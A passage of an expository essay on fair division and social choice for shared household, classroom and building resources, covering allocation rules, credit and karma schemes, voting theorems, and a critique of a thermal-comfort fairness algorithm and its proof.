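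This result does not hold for several resources. *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) shows that applying the uniform rule to each resource separately is still strategy-proof but can be inefficient. If two households both want more than half of the water and more than half of the electricity, each gets half of both, even if one would willingly swap electricity for water.

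Max-min also lets a household gain water by registering as two, which proportional division does not. Suppose the third household does this, with each registration claiming 45 gallons. Its proportional share is still 54 gallons in total, but under max-min each registration gets 23.3 gallons, raising the household's total from 35 to 46.7. O'Neill proved that, given a few standard conditions such as symmetry and continuity, proportional division is the only rule under which no one gains by splitting or merging claims. So the choice between the two rules depends partly on whether a utility finds it easier to verify how much people need or how many households there are.

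### When more is always better

Sprumont's theorem assumes that people can have too much, which may not be true of a household with a storage tank. If the first household can store any surplus, it gains under max-min by claiming 90, because its share rises from 20 to 30 gallons.

*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies claimants who always want more but must bear a cost to support their claims, such as providing documents or risking a fine. This cost is a fixed amount for each true unit claimed and an equal or higher fixed amount for each false unit. Under max-min, the first household gains a full gallon for each extra gallon it claims between 20 and 30, so it will be deterred only if each false gallon costs it at least the value of a gallon. The third household gains nothing from claiming more than 35, so any charge for proving a true claim will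 lead it to claim less than it needs. Max-min therefore guarantees honest reports only if true claims are free to prove and false ones cost at least as much as they could bring in. The same holds for proportional shares.

For three claimants, Zumer and colleagues show that a relative of the Talmud's rule tolerates the widest range of costs. It keeps claims honest as long as claiming a unit costs at most a third of a unit when the claim is true and at least two thirds when it is false. In the water example, it would give the households 6.7, 16.7 and 66.7 gallons. Giving so little to the households with small demands is a serious drawback if they need the water for drinking and washing.

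### From the largest total to the best worst case

So far we have assumed that a gallon is worth the same to everyone, up to their demand. Every division that wastes nothing therefore has the same total benefit, 90, and max-min does not reduce it. Max-min conflicts with maximizing total benefit when some people benefit more per gallon than others.

Economists and engineers often handle it with a family of rules called α-fairness. If u_i is person i's benefit, the rule maximises

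W = Σ u_i^(1−α) / (1 − α)

for α other than 1, and Σ log u_i for α = 1. With α = 0 it maximises the total benefit, and as α grows without limit it approaches max-min. The middle case, α = 1, is proportional fairness. It amounts to maximising the product of everyone's benefits, and *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) notes that engineers use it for sharing bandwidth and timing traffic signals.

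Proportional fairness picks the division from which any change would bring total percentage losses at least as large as the total percentage gains. If every household benefits equally from each gallon, that division is 20, 35 and 35, which differs from the proportional shares. Moving to the proportional shares would reduce the first two households' amounts by 40% and 31% and increase the third's by only 54%.

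Now let the third household get twice as much benefit from each gallon as the others, perhaps because it grows vegetables:

| α | Gallons | Benefits | Total benefit | Loss of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (largest total) | 0, 0, 90 | 0, 0, 180 | 180 | 0% |
| ½ | 20, 23.3, 46.7 | 20, 23.3, 93.3 | 136.7 | 24% |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 20, 35, 35 | 20, 35, 70 | 125 | 31% |
| ∞ (max-min) | 20, 40, 30 | 20, 40, 60 | 120 | 33% |

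Moving from the largest total to proportional fairness causes most of the loss in the total, and moving on to max-min adds little to it. The value of α also determines how much one person can lose so that another gains one unit. If one person has twice another's benefit, the rule allows taking up to 2^α units from the richer to give the poorer one unit, which is 2 units when α is 1 and 4 when α is 2.

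The gallons in the α = 1 row did not change when the third household's benefits doubled, because doubling someone's benefits only adds a constant to the sum of logarithms that proportional fairness maximizes. Proportional fairness therefore needs no common unit for comparing people's benefits, unlike the other rules in the family. This is an advantage for a water utility that can meter gallons but not benefits.

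*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) studies the loss in the last column, which economists call the price of fairness. In the worst case, this loss can approach the entire total as the number of people grows, according to *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026), but it may be small when people's benefits are similar. The worst case for large groups is not very informative about a household or a classroom.

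### Fixed weights

The weighted share w_i R, which Zhao and colleagues use, does not depend on demand. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the households get 45, 27 and 18 gallons. The first wastes 25 gallons while the other two fall short of their thresholds.

Suitable weights can reproduce any division. Weights of 0.13, 0.27 and 0.60 give the proportional shares, and 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39 give the max-min shares. The formula therefore determines little until someone specifies how the weights respond to demand. Weights that respond slowly can easily be wrong. If the first and third households swap demands overnight and the max-min weights stay the same, the first household gets 20 gallons when it wants 90, and the third gets 35 when it wants 20.

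The utility can avoid this waste by filling shares at speeds proportional to the weights and stopping each household at its demand. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first household stops at 20 gallons, the second stops at 40, and the third gets the remaining 30. The weights still favour the first household, but it no longer gets more water than it demands. If the weights don't depend on what people report, this weighted version resists exaggeration just as ordinary max-min does.

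### Storage and repeated decisions

If the same demands recur every day, max-min satisfies the first two households every day and the third never. Storage can help if demands vary. Suppose the third household uses 90 gallons to water a garden every other day. Without a tank, the utility can satisfy only two households on a watering day, and 30 gallons go unused on the day between. If the third household has a tank, it can store those 30 gallons and then needs only 42 more to reach its threshold of 72. The remaining 48 gallons are just enough for the other two households, which need 16 and 32.

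Without storage, a controller can keep accounts instead. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example with three users who each contribute one unit of a shared resource per round. The first two want 2 units in each of three rounds. The third wants nothing in the first two rounds and 6 units in the last. Applying max-min separately in each round gives them totals of 4, 4 and 1, although each wanted 6 in total, so the third user gets nothing in return for the two units it gave up earlier.

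Their own rule, LendRecoup, gives a user one credit for each unit lent and takes one away for each unit borrowed. Each user has priority for a number of units equal to their own contribution plus their credit balance. After two rounds the balances are −1, −1 and +2, so the third user has priority for all 3 units in the last round, and everyone ends up with 3 units in total.

Such accounts again give users a reason to lie. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no anonymous rule that honours credits in this way can be both strategy-proof and efficient. In their proof, a user who wants one unit in the first round pretends to want none. The unit goes to someone else, who falls into debt. By the fifth round the liar has 4.5 units, instead of the 4 they would have had by telling the truth. LendRecoup resists lies aimed only at the current round, so cheating requires some ability to predict future demand.

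They also ran simulations on records of computing demand from a Google cluster, with 50 users over 500 rounds. Under LendRecoup, as under max-min in each round, nobody did worse than they would have by keeping their own resources. Two rules that favour whoever has received least so far left about 36% of users worse off, though the worst affected lost only about 4%. But those two rules spread resources more evenly relative to what users had contributed. The worst-off user received about 40% as much per unit contributed as the best-off user, compared with 26% under LendRecoup and 8% under max-min.

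One of those two rules is Karma, a 2023 credit system for computing clusters in which one credit always buys the same amount. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) argues that a unit should cost more credits when many teams want it, and gives examples in which fixed prices lead to inefficient or unfair results. With a fixed price, users cannot show that their need is more urgent today than it was yesterday.

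### Bidding with credits

Other schemes, also called karma, let people express urgency by bidding. Everyone starts with some credits that they can't sell. The highest bidders get the resource and pay in credits, which the system then shares among everybody, so those who yield today can outbid others later. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a version in which all winners pay the lowest winning bid. *Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma* (2026) proposes hourly auctions of this kind for charging stations, with a fixed price in money so that richer drivers can't buy priority.

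Much of the theory assumes that people bid well. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) relaxes this assumption for a different moneyless scheme. It presents a simple strategy that is close to the best response when everyone uses it and still guarantees its user a fairly high benefit if the others behave erratically or collude.

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) tested bidding with 400 people recruited online, in 20 groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, the software paired people at random to compete for one resource and told each of them privately how many points it was worth to them. In half the groups, it was worth 1 or 5 points with equal probability. In the other half, it was worth 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise. Points were converted into pay. Each person began with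 9 credits to bid with and saw the opponent's bid only after both had bid.

Nineteen of the 20 groups scored more than random allocation would have given them on average. The median gain was 5.2% in the first set of groups and 9.1% in the second. Always giving the resource to the person who valued it more would have raised scores by about 33% and 50%, so the participants captured less than a fifth of the possible gain. Their most common mistake was to bid too much when the resource was worth little to them.

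Simulated turn-taking did about as well as random allocation, because turns take no account of urgency. Elokda and colleagues ranked participants by their gains and compared each tenth with the same tenth under turn-taking. The top eight tenths did better with credits, but the bottom tenth did worse even than under random allocation. It consisted largely of people who had stopped taking part, for whom the software bid zero. In a home or a housing block, those might be residents who are ill, busy or confused by the app, so a scheme that leaves people worse off for not bidding would need a default that bids for them.

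Practice or training may help a lot. In a smaller trial, 28 graduate students from a game theory class reached a median gain of 37%, compared with 13% for the online participants under the same rules. Limiting people to bidding either nothing or half their credits made no significant difference to the gains, so a real system could probably use a single button for "I need this now". However, the points in the experiment stood for money, and participants did not risk going without water.

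Credits have also worked outside the laboratory. American food banks use "shares" to bid for donated food, and the system redistributes the shares at the end of each day. Elokda and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Canice Prendergast that found large gains in participation and in the flow of donations. Unlike most households, food banks have staff to decide when to bid.

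## What theory shows about choosing one option for everyone

A controller choosing among three modes (a break, virtual reality headsets on, and headsets off) could number them 1, 2 and 3 and average the pupils' requests. If each of three pupils wants a different mode, the mean is 2 and everybody puts on a headset. But if the break had been number 2, the same pupils would have got a break. The median also depends on the numbering, because the modes, unlike temperatures, have no order unless there is one in the pupils' preferences.

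The controller can use rankings instead. Take three pupils, Ada, Ben and Cleo:

| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Break | Headsets on | Headsets off |
| Ben | Headsets on | Headsets off | Break |
| Cleo | Headsets off | Break | Headsets on |

### Five voting rules

Under plurality, the mode with the most first choices wins. Under approval voting, each pupil approves as many modes as they like and the one with the most approvals wins. Borda scoring gives a mode 3 points for each first choice, 2 for each second and 1 for each last. A veto rule removes every mode that somebody ranks last. The controller can also pick one pupil at random and use that pupil's first choice.

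None of these rules produces a single winner for Ada, Ben and Cleo. Every mode gets one first choice and 6 Borda points, and the veto removes all three. Because each mode appears exactly once in each position of the pupils' rankings, any rule that treats all pupils alike and all modes alike must produce a tie. The controller must then break it by chance, by a default, or by using a record of who lost last time.

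The rules come apart if Cleo gets tired and adopts Ada's ranking:

| Rule | Original rankings | Cleo agrees with Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Three-way tie | Break |
| Approval of first choices only | Three-way tie | Break |
| Approval of first and second choices | Three-way tie | Headsets on |
| Borda scoring | Three-way tie | Tie between break and headsets on |
| Veto of anyone's last choice | Nothing left | Headsets on |
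| Random pupil decides | One-third chance each | Break ⅔, headsets on ⅓ |

Two pupils like the break best, but Ben ranks it last. Nobody ranks "headsets on" last. Plurality voting misses this difference because it counts only first choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which an option wins with 34% of the vote although the other 66% rank it last. Approval voting can reflect the difference between the two options, but the result depends on which options each pupil considers good enough to approve.

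The economist Dennis Mueller proposed "voting by veto" in 1978 to protect individuals. People take turns striking out options until one is left. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), nobody then ends up with their worst outcome. This requires one more option than there are people, because anyone without a veto can end up with their last choice. With three pupils and three modes, only two pupils get to strike. If Ada strikes headsets off and Ben strikes the break, the class gets headsets on, which is Cleo's last choice.

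In 1981, Hervé Moulin proposed rationing vetoes so that a given fraction of the people can veto roughly the same fraction of the options. A group of t people out of n can veto ⌈mt/n⌉ − 1 of the m options, where the brackets mean rounding up. If three pupils are choosing among three modes, one pupil alone can veto nothing, but two who share a last choice can block it. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) restates Moulin's result that at least one option always survives, and that no survivor is the last choice of more than n/m people, which is ten in a class of 30 with three modes. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) sets out to fix a later veto rule whose tied winners can include an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative.

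Drawing a pupil at random makes weights easy to interpret, since a weight of 0.5 can be a 50% chance of deciding. But Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that it leaves no room for compromise. If two pupils rank the headset modes break, on, off and the third ranks them off, on, break, "on" is everyone's second choice, so it has no chance of winning.

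### A majority that goes round in circles

With the original rankings, Ada and Cleo prefer a break to headsets on, Ada and Ben prefer headsets on to headsets off, and Ben and Cleo prefer headsets off to a break. Each mode wins one comparison and loses the other, both by two votes to one, so whichever mode the controller picks, two of the three pupils would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

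A controller that compares two modes and then compares the winner with the third will always choose a mode, but the choice depends on the order of comparison, so whoever programs that order determines the result. If the controller first compares a break with headsets on, it ends up choosing headsets off. If it first compares headsets on with headsets off, it chooses a break, and if it first compares headsets off with a break, it chooses headsets on.

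Cycles needn't be common. Leaving out ties, three pupils can rank three modes in 216 ways, and only 12 of these (one in 18) produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely, cycles become more frequent as people and options are added. But even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Arrow's theorem

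Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other procedure could turn individual rankings into a group ranking without such trouble. His theorem covers two or more people and three or more options. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), no procedure meets all five of these conditions:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings, including ones with ties.
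2. **Social ordering.** It always produces a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
3. **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
4. **Nondictatorship.** There is no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

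A controller might need a full ranking so that it has a second choice when the headsets run out of charge. Arrow's theorem shows that no method using rankings alone can produce one while meeting all five conditions for every possible class. This doesn't imply that the controller will often go wrong. Pairwise majority voting violates only the second condition, and only when majority preferences form a cycle.

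Borda scoring violates the fifth condition. When Cleo agrees with Ada, the break and "headsets on" tie at 7 points each. If Ada then moves "headsets on" from second place to last, the break wins by 7 to 6, although everyone still ranks those two options in the same order. Ada therefore has a reason to make that change even if it misstates her preferences. Borda is said to have answered this objection by saying that his scheme was meant for honest people.

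### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that the problem is not peculiar to Borda. Their theorem concerns rules that choose a winner and don't need to rank the rest. No such rule can do all of the following:

1. accept every possible combination of rankings;
2. always choose exactly one option, without using chance;
3. have at least three options that win under some combination of rankings;
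4. avoid having a dictator, meaning one person who always gets an option they like at least as much as any other that can win;
5. be strategy-proof.

If a controller always picks one of the three modes, could pick any of them, and doesn't simply obey one pupil, then for some set of rankings a pupil gains by lying about their own.

A short argument from Brandt and colleagues shows how a pupil can gain by lying under majority voting. Suppose the controller picks the mode that beats both others, if there is one, and picks headsets off when there is a cycle. Ada and Ben keep their original rankings, but Cleo's true ranking is now off, on, break. Headsets on beats both other modes and should win. If Cleo claims to prefer a break to headsets on, the cycle returns and the class gets headsets off, Cleo's favourite. If the controller picks a different mode when there is a cycle, another pupil can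 gain by lying in the same way.

Some writers doubt that people would misreport their preferences to get a better result, because they would need to know how everyone else was voting and then work out which false vote would help them most. That calculation is very hard in large elections under some rules, but the difficulty offers little protection in a group of three pupils who sit together every day. A controller that infers preferences from sensors is harder to deceive, although a teenager could probably still pretend to be drowsy.

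With only two options, the theorem doesn't apply and majority voting is strategy-proof. A school could put breaks on a fixed timetable and let pupils vote only on the headsets.

### Restricted preferences, ratings and chance

Cycles also disappear when preferences share a structure. Suppose all the pupils order the modes by effort, from break to headsets off to headsets on, and have single-peaked preferences on that scale. With an odd number of pupils, the median pupil's favourite then beats every other mode. Morreau (2014) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the original rankings don't fit this pattern, whatever order the modes are put in. The middle mode can't be anybody's last choice, but in those rankings each mode is some pupil's last choice. Amartya Sen showed that a weaker condition prevents cycles among three options when nobody is indifferent: there must be an option that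 nobody ranks in a particular position, such as last. A controller can check this condition before relying on a majority vote.

Ratings carry more information than rankings. Let the pupils grade each mode:

| Mode | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break | Excellent | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Headsets on | Good | Excellent | Poor | Good |
| Headsets off | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |

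These grades match the original rankings, but headsets on now wins outright. Choosing by median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, but it still has Gibbard and Satterthwaite's problem. Cleo, who prefers the break to headsets on, can make the break win by grading it excellent instead of fair, which raises its median to excellent. The method also assumes that "good" means the same to everyone. If pupils may have very different standards, the controller learns no more from grades than from rankings, and an impossibility much like Arrow's applies again.

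Choosing by lottery gets around the second theorem but has drawbacks. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, when nobody is indifferent between options, drawing a person with fixed probabilities and following their first choice is the only strategy-proof method that never picks an option everyone ranks below another. Brandt and colleagues found that, with three or more people and m options, no strategy-proof lottery can guarantee more than a 2/m chance to an option that beats every other by majority. With three modes, that limit is two chances in three. A lottery based on Borda points is also strategy-proof, but when Cleo agrees with Ada it has a 22% chance of choosing headsets off, even though all three pupils prefer headsets on.

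If people are indifferent between some options, the usual method puts the people in a random order. The first person narrows the list to their favourites, the next narrows what remains, and so on. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, show that everyone may prefer a different lottery to the one this method produces. They also prove that, with at least four people and four options, no even-handed extension of the random draw is both strategy-proof and free of this problem. The proof does not cover groups of three.

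### Selection by weighted effect

For lessons, Zhao and colleagues use the rule of taking the largest w_i k_i. This rule works with amounts, so it can distinguish a mild dislike of headsets from nausea.

But k_i covers only the effect on the *other* pupils, so the rule leaves out the pupil who proposed the action. Suppose Ada is exhausted and the modes would have these effects:

| Mode | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Effect on the others, k | Total effect |
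|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break (Ada's wish) | +5 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +4 |
| Headsets on (Ben's wish) | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Headsets off (Cleo's wish) | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

With equal weights, the rule picks "headsets on", although the break would do twice as much good overall. Even a weight of 1 wouldn't help Ada, because the break would then score −1 and the other two modes would score 0.

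The one advantage of leaving out the proposer is that pupils can't promote their own wish by exaggerating how much they need it, though they can still sabotage the alternatives. If Cleo seems to get dizzy in a headset, so that the +1 becomes −1, the k for headsets on falls from +1 to −1 and headsets off wins. Leaving out the proposer also gives the same action different scores depending on who proposes it. If Cleo wanted a break too and would gain 1 from it, the break would have a k of 0 as Ada's proposal and 4 as Cleo's.

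A second problem is that raising a neglected pupil's weight can backfire, since weights work backwards when effects are negative. Suppose Ada's wish would set Ben back by 3 and Ben's wish would set Ada back by 2, and the controller raises Ada's weight because Ada has been losing:

| Weights (Ada, Ben) | Score of Ada's wish | Score of Ben's wish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | −2.1 | −0.6 |

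The help has tripled Ben's lead. Ada's wish is chosen only if Ada's weight drops below 0.4. When one action helps the other pupils and another harms them, positive weights make no difference. The weights work as intended only among actions that benefit the other pupils.

A controller might learn to sometimes lower a neglected pupil's weight. But in the design by Zhao and colleagues, the network that adjusts the weights receives information only about how satisfied the pupils have been relative to one another, not about the effects. It therefore cannot directly determine whether raising or lowering a weight will help on a given day.

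One change repairs both faults. Let e_j(a) be the effect of mode a on pupil j, and choose the mode that maximizes the weighted total for everyone:

a = argmax over all modes of Σ w_j e_j(a)

With equal weights, this gives Ada the break. It also includes modes that are nobody's first choice, one of which might be the best compromise. Raising a pupil's weight, while the others' weights shrink in proportion, can now only improve the position of that pupil's best mode relative to the rest. In the two-pupil example, suppose each pupil would gain 1 from their own wish. With equal weights, Ada's wish scores −1.0 and Ben's −0.5. With weights of 0.7 for Ada and 0.3 for Ben, the scores are −0.2 and −1.1, so Ada's wish wins.

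If a constant is added to every effect to make them all positive, the choice of constant can decide the result. For example, if Ada's effect is −3 with a weight of 0.7 and Ben's is −2 with a weight of 0.3, adding 4 makes Ada win by 0.7 to 0.6, but adding 3.5 makes Ben win by 0.45 to 0.35.

The weighted total brings back the temptation to exaggerate one's own needs. Like the original rule, it also depends on comparing effects between people. Zhao and colleagues give their eight learning states evenly spaced values from worst to best, so moving one pupil from the worst state to the next one up counts exactly as much as moving another from the second-best state to the best. Different spacing could change the choice, and the order of the states doesn't show which spacing is right.

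If those numbers seem too doubtful, the weights can be applied to approvals instead. Each pupil's weight counts towards every mode they approve, and the mode with the highest total wins. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, if pupils approve their first and second choices from the original rankings, headsets on wins with 0.8, ahead of the break with 0.7 and headsets off with 0.5. *The Obnoxious Facility Location Game with Dichotomous Preferences* (2021) proves that this method is strategy-proof if the weights are public and each person sees every option as either good or bad. Pupils with a favourite among the modes they approve may still gain by approving only that one.

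### When the estimated effects are wrong

Even a sound formula can choose badly if its inputs are off. In the earlier example, the first pupil's choice, with an effect of 2 and a weight of 0.7, beats the third pupil's by 1.4 to 0.8. If that effect is really 1, the score is 0.7 and the third pupil's choice should have won. In general, if each effect may be wrong by up to ε, the choice of i over j is safe only when

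w_i k_i − w_j k_j > ε(w_i + w_j)

With equal weights and true effects of 4 and 2, independent, normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 2 would put the two effects in the wrong order about 24% of the time. An error that changes the sign of an effect is more harmful under the original rule, because it also changes whether extra weight helps or hurts.

Errors that always go the same way are worse because they don't even out over a term. Zhao and colleagues sorted 15 participants into three profiles by how well they tolerated virtual reality, and modelled how each profile responds to the three modes. A pupil who gets dizzy sooner than their profile predicts would end up in a headset too often. The simulated lessons cannot reveal such errors because the same models generate both the pupils' behaviour and the estimates of how they will react.

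A controller could at least compare the gap between the top two scores with the likely error in those scores. If the gap is smaller than the error, the scores give little reason to prefer either mode. The controller could then ask the pupils how they feel, hear their reasons, or draw lots using the weights as probabilities.

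## Proofs about fairness over repeated decisions

People who share a house or a classroom make decisions together repeatedly, so a controller can record who lost out in one decision and favour them in the next. Judging such a rule requires a way to count losses and a limit on how unevenly they may build up.

Shin (2019), in *Addressing Privacy, Fairness, and Scalability Challenges for Context-Aware Applications in Smart Environments*, proposes both for heating. The relevant chapter first appeared in 2017 as a paper with Roberto Yus, Sharad Mehrotra and Nalini Venkatasubramanian. Occupants vote on the seven-point PMV scale, from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), and the controller combines the votes v_i into one value, a, on the same scale. The votes describe how people feel at the current temperature, not which temperature they want. In Shin's simulations, a combined value of −3 or +3 changes the temperature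 by 1°C every 30 minutes, values nearer zero change it more slowly, and 0 leaves it unchanged.

A person's loss in one round is the distance between their vote and the combined value, L_i = |v_i − a|. Their extra loss is their own loss minus the group's average loss:

E_i = L_i − (L_1 + ... + L_N) / N

A person's accumulated extra loss is the sum of their extra losses over all rounds so far. It is positive for people who have done worse than average and negative for people who have done better, and it always adds up to zero across the group. Shin calls a rule fair if everyone's accumulated extra loss stays between −M and M for some fixed number M, however many rounds there are. The idea comes from carpooling, where each member should at any point have driven roughly their share of the rides they took part in.

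Shin's main example is a room of six in which five people vote −3 and one, Karl, votes +3. Majority rule and the median both give −3, as does a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest 20% of votes before averaging. The five lose nothing and Karl loses 6, so the average loss is 1 and Karl's extra loss is 5. If the votes stay the same, Karl's accumulated extra loss reaches 500 after 100 rounds. The mean gives −2, so the five lose 1 each and Karl loses 5, and his accumulated extra loss still grows by 10/3 every round. None of the four rules is fair under the definition.

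### The algorithm and its proof

As the chapter describes it, Shin's algorithm tries each of the seven possible values in every round. For each value, it calculates what everyone's accumulated extra loss would become and finds the largest, ignoring sign. It then picks the value that makes this figure smallest. In the room of six, the figure is 5 for −3 and +3, 10/3 for −2 and +2, 5/3 for −1 and +1, and zero for 0. The algorithm therefore chooses 0, everyone's total stays at zero, and the next round is the same.

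Later in the chapter, though, Shin presents a "variant" that uses this same test and calls it unfair, because in one case its accumulated extra losses grow without limit. The proof of fairness is for another rule, in which the controller applies the vote of whoever has the highest accumulated extra loss. The results also list two separate algorithms. The chapter's main description is most likely of the variant. This section calls the rule in that description the balancing rule and the one in the proof the priority rule.

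The theorem puts everyone's accumulated extra loss below 7N, which is 42 in the room of six. Its proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose Karl is the first person to pass 7N. The controller can't have applied Karl's vote in that round, because he would have lost nothing. Somebody else, say Erin, must have had a total at least as high as his beforehand.
2. One round adds less than 7 to anybody's total, so Karl and Erin both had more than 7(N − 1).
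3. Both started at zero, so go back to a round in which both their totals rose. The controller must have applied a third person's vote, so that person's total was at least as high. Now three people have more than 7(N − 2).
4. Each further step back adds another person, until all N people have totals above 7.
5. That is impossible, because the totals add up to zero.

Step 3 assumes that Karl's and Erin's totals rose in the same round. The proof labels this case (a) but omits the case in which they rose in different rounds, where the theorem fails. Suppose Ada always votes +3, Ben always votes −3, and Cleo alternates between +3 and −3, starting with +3. Ties go to Ada.

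| After round | Vote applied | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada's, +3 | −2 | +4 | −2 |
| 2 | Ben's, −3 | +2 | +2 | −4 |
| 3 | Ada's, +3 | 0 | +6 | −6 |
| 4 | Ben's, −3 | +4 | +4 | −8 |

Every two rounds, Ada's and Ben's totals each rise by 2 and Cleo's falls by 4. In round 19, Ben's total reaches 22, past the supposed limit of 21, and it keeps growing. So the priority rule isn't fair under Shin's definition either.

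Carpooling is a misleading guide to heating decisions because only the driver bears the burden of a ride, and everybody else benefits equally. One heating decision can suit several people at once, and Cleo gets what she wants in every round without ever having priority. Shin uses this difference to explain why simple rotation and a known carpooling algorithm would fail, but the priority rule has the same weakness.

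### Simulated meetings and a simulated building

Shin simulated a weekly half-hour meeting of ten people, at least four of whom voted each time. Each person had a fixed temperature profile. At 23°C, for example, someone who liked warmth voted −1 and someone who liked cold voted +2. In one version nine of the ten people liked cold, and in the other the group was evenly split.

Accumulated extra losses kept growing under the conventional rules (majority, mean, trimmed mean and median) but levelled off under both of Shin's algorithms. Under the conventional rules, the losses grew even in the evenly split group, because random attendance still produced lopsided meetings. The main algorithm, presumably the priority rule, caused more discomfort on average than the conventional rules. The increase was largest when nine in ten people liked the cold, since each turn for the minority left nearly everyone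 else uncomfortable.

The larger simulation used Wi-Fi records from a six-storey building at the University of California, Irvine. After filtering out passers-by, Shin had 1,065 devices, which stood for people, moving among 64 access points, which stood for heating zones. The data covered five days, from 8 am to 8 pm. At the end, the highest and lowest accumulated extra losses were:

| | Majority | Mean | Trimmed mean | Main algorithm | Balancing variant |
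|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% like cold: highest | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 90% like cold: lowest | −3 | −1.5 | −1 | −5.33 | −0.83 |
| Even split: highest | 8.5 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Even split: lowest | −6.5 | −2.16 | −2.16 | −5.33 | −0.66 |

With an even split, the main algorithm left a wider gap between the luckiest and unluckiest person than the plain mean did. Shin attributes this to most zones rarely holding more than a few people. The variant, which Shin calls unfair, produced by far the most equal results. But five days of data can't show whether a rule is fair in Shin's sense, because the definition concerns what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit.

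When preferences were evenly split, Shin reports average discomfort per person of 0.25 under the main algorithm, 0.20 under majority rule and 0.48 under the variant. When most people liked cold, the figures were 0.11, 0.06 and 0.8. Shin describes the variant's figures as similar to those of the other rules and suggests that it may be a good trade-off between fairness and comfort. Unless the figures contain a misprint, the variant caused more than twice as much discomfort as majority rule in the first setting and about thirteen times as much in the second.

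Ma (2023), in *Diversity and Sustainability Trade-offs in Group Thermal Comfort Provision*, also considered energy use. Ma simulated five strategies in five cities: following the majority, letting the set-point drift towards the outdoor temperature, favouring people with past losses, a hybrid of these three, and a constant 23°C. Ma measured equality by how widely people's accumulated extra losses were spread.

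Majority rule did best on comfort, the fairness and hybrid strategies on equality, and the drift and hybrid strategies on energy. The hybrid generally scored highest when Ma averaged each strategy's z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a result lies from the mean of the strategies compared. Averaging the z-scores gives comfort, equality and energy equal weight, and adding or removing a strategy can change all the scores. A landlord who cares mostly about energy and a tenant who is always cold could reasonably weight the three differently.

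*Co-zyBench*, by Ma, Yus and Bouloukakis, is a testing tool for this kind of comparison. It links a digital model of a building and its heating to a model of the occupants. The version in *A customizable benchmarking tool for evaluating personalized thermal comfort provisioning* (Ma, Panic and colleagues, 2025) also reports carbon emissions.

### What equal losses can cost

In the room of six, choosing 0 means leaving the temperature alone while five people are as cold as the scale allows and one is as hot. Everybody loses 3 in every round:

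| Choice | Loss of each of the five | Karl's loss | Total | How often the choice matches a person's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always −3 (majority) | 0 | 6 | 6 | The five always, Karl never |
| Always −2 (mean) | 1 | 5 | 10 | Nobody ever |
| Always 0 | 3 | 3 | 18 | Nobody ever |
| −3 and +3 in alternation (average per round) | 3 | 3 | 18 | Everyone half the time |

The priority rule produces the alternation in the last row. After one round at −3, Karl has the highest total and gets his turn, which brings everyone back to zero. Alternating and staying at 0 are equally fair under the definition and produce the same average loss. But if people tolerate a distance of 2 points, for example, alternating satisfies each of them half the time and staying at 0 satisfies nobody. If discomfort instead grows with the square of the distance, staying at 0 gives each person a loss of 9 per round, and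 alternating gives an average loss of 18.

No fair rule can bring the total loss below 18 as long as these votes continue. The five each lose 3 + a and Karl loses 3 − a, so their average losses are equal only if a averages zero. Compared with the mean, fairness therefore lowers Karl's loss by 2 points per round and raises the other five's combined loss by 10. Some people would accept this large increase to avoid leaving one person miserable.

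The definition's requirement is harder to defend when the votes are −3, 0 and +3. If the controller always chooses 0, the two outer people lose 3 each and the middle person loses nothing, so the middle person's accumulated extra loss falls by 2 every round and the rule is unfair. To be fair, the controller has to make the middle person lose 3 on average too, which it can do only by choosing −3 and +3 equally often and never choosing anything else. This is levelling down, because the middle person ends up worse off while the two outer people still lose 3 on average.

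It is easy to construct a rule that meets Shin's definition for any fixed group. The rule alternates between −3 and +3 each time the same combination of votes recurs. Someone who votes v loses 3 + v one time and 3 − v the next, a total of 6 for any vote, so extra losses cancel out after every pair. There are only 7^N combinations of votes, and each can leave at most one pair unfinished, so the total extra losses have a fixed limit. But this rule would alternately heat and cool a room even if all its occupants voted 0, so the definition needs at least a second condition, such as never choosing a value when another is better for everyone.

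### Voting with a memory

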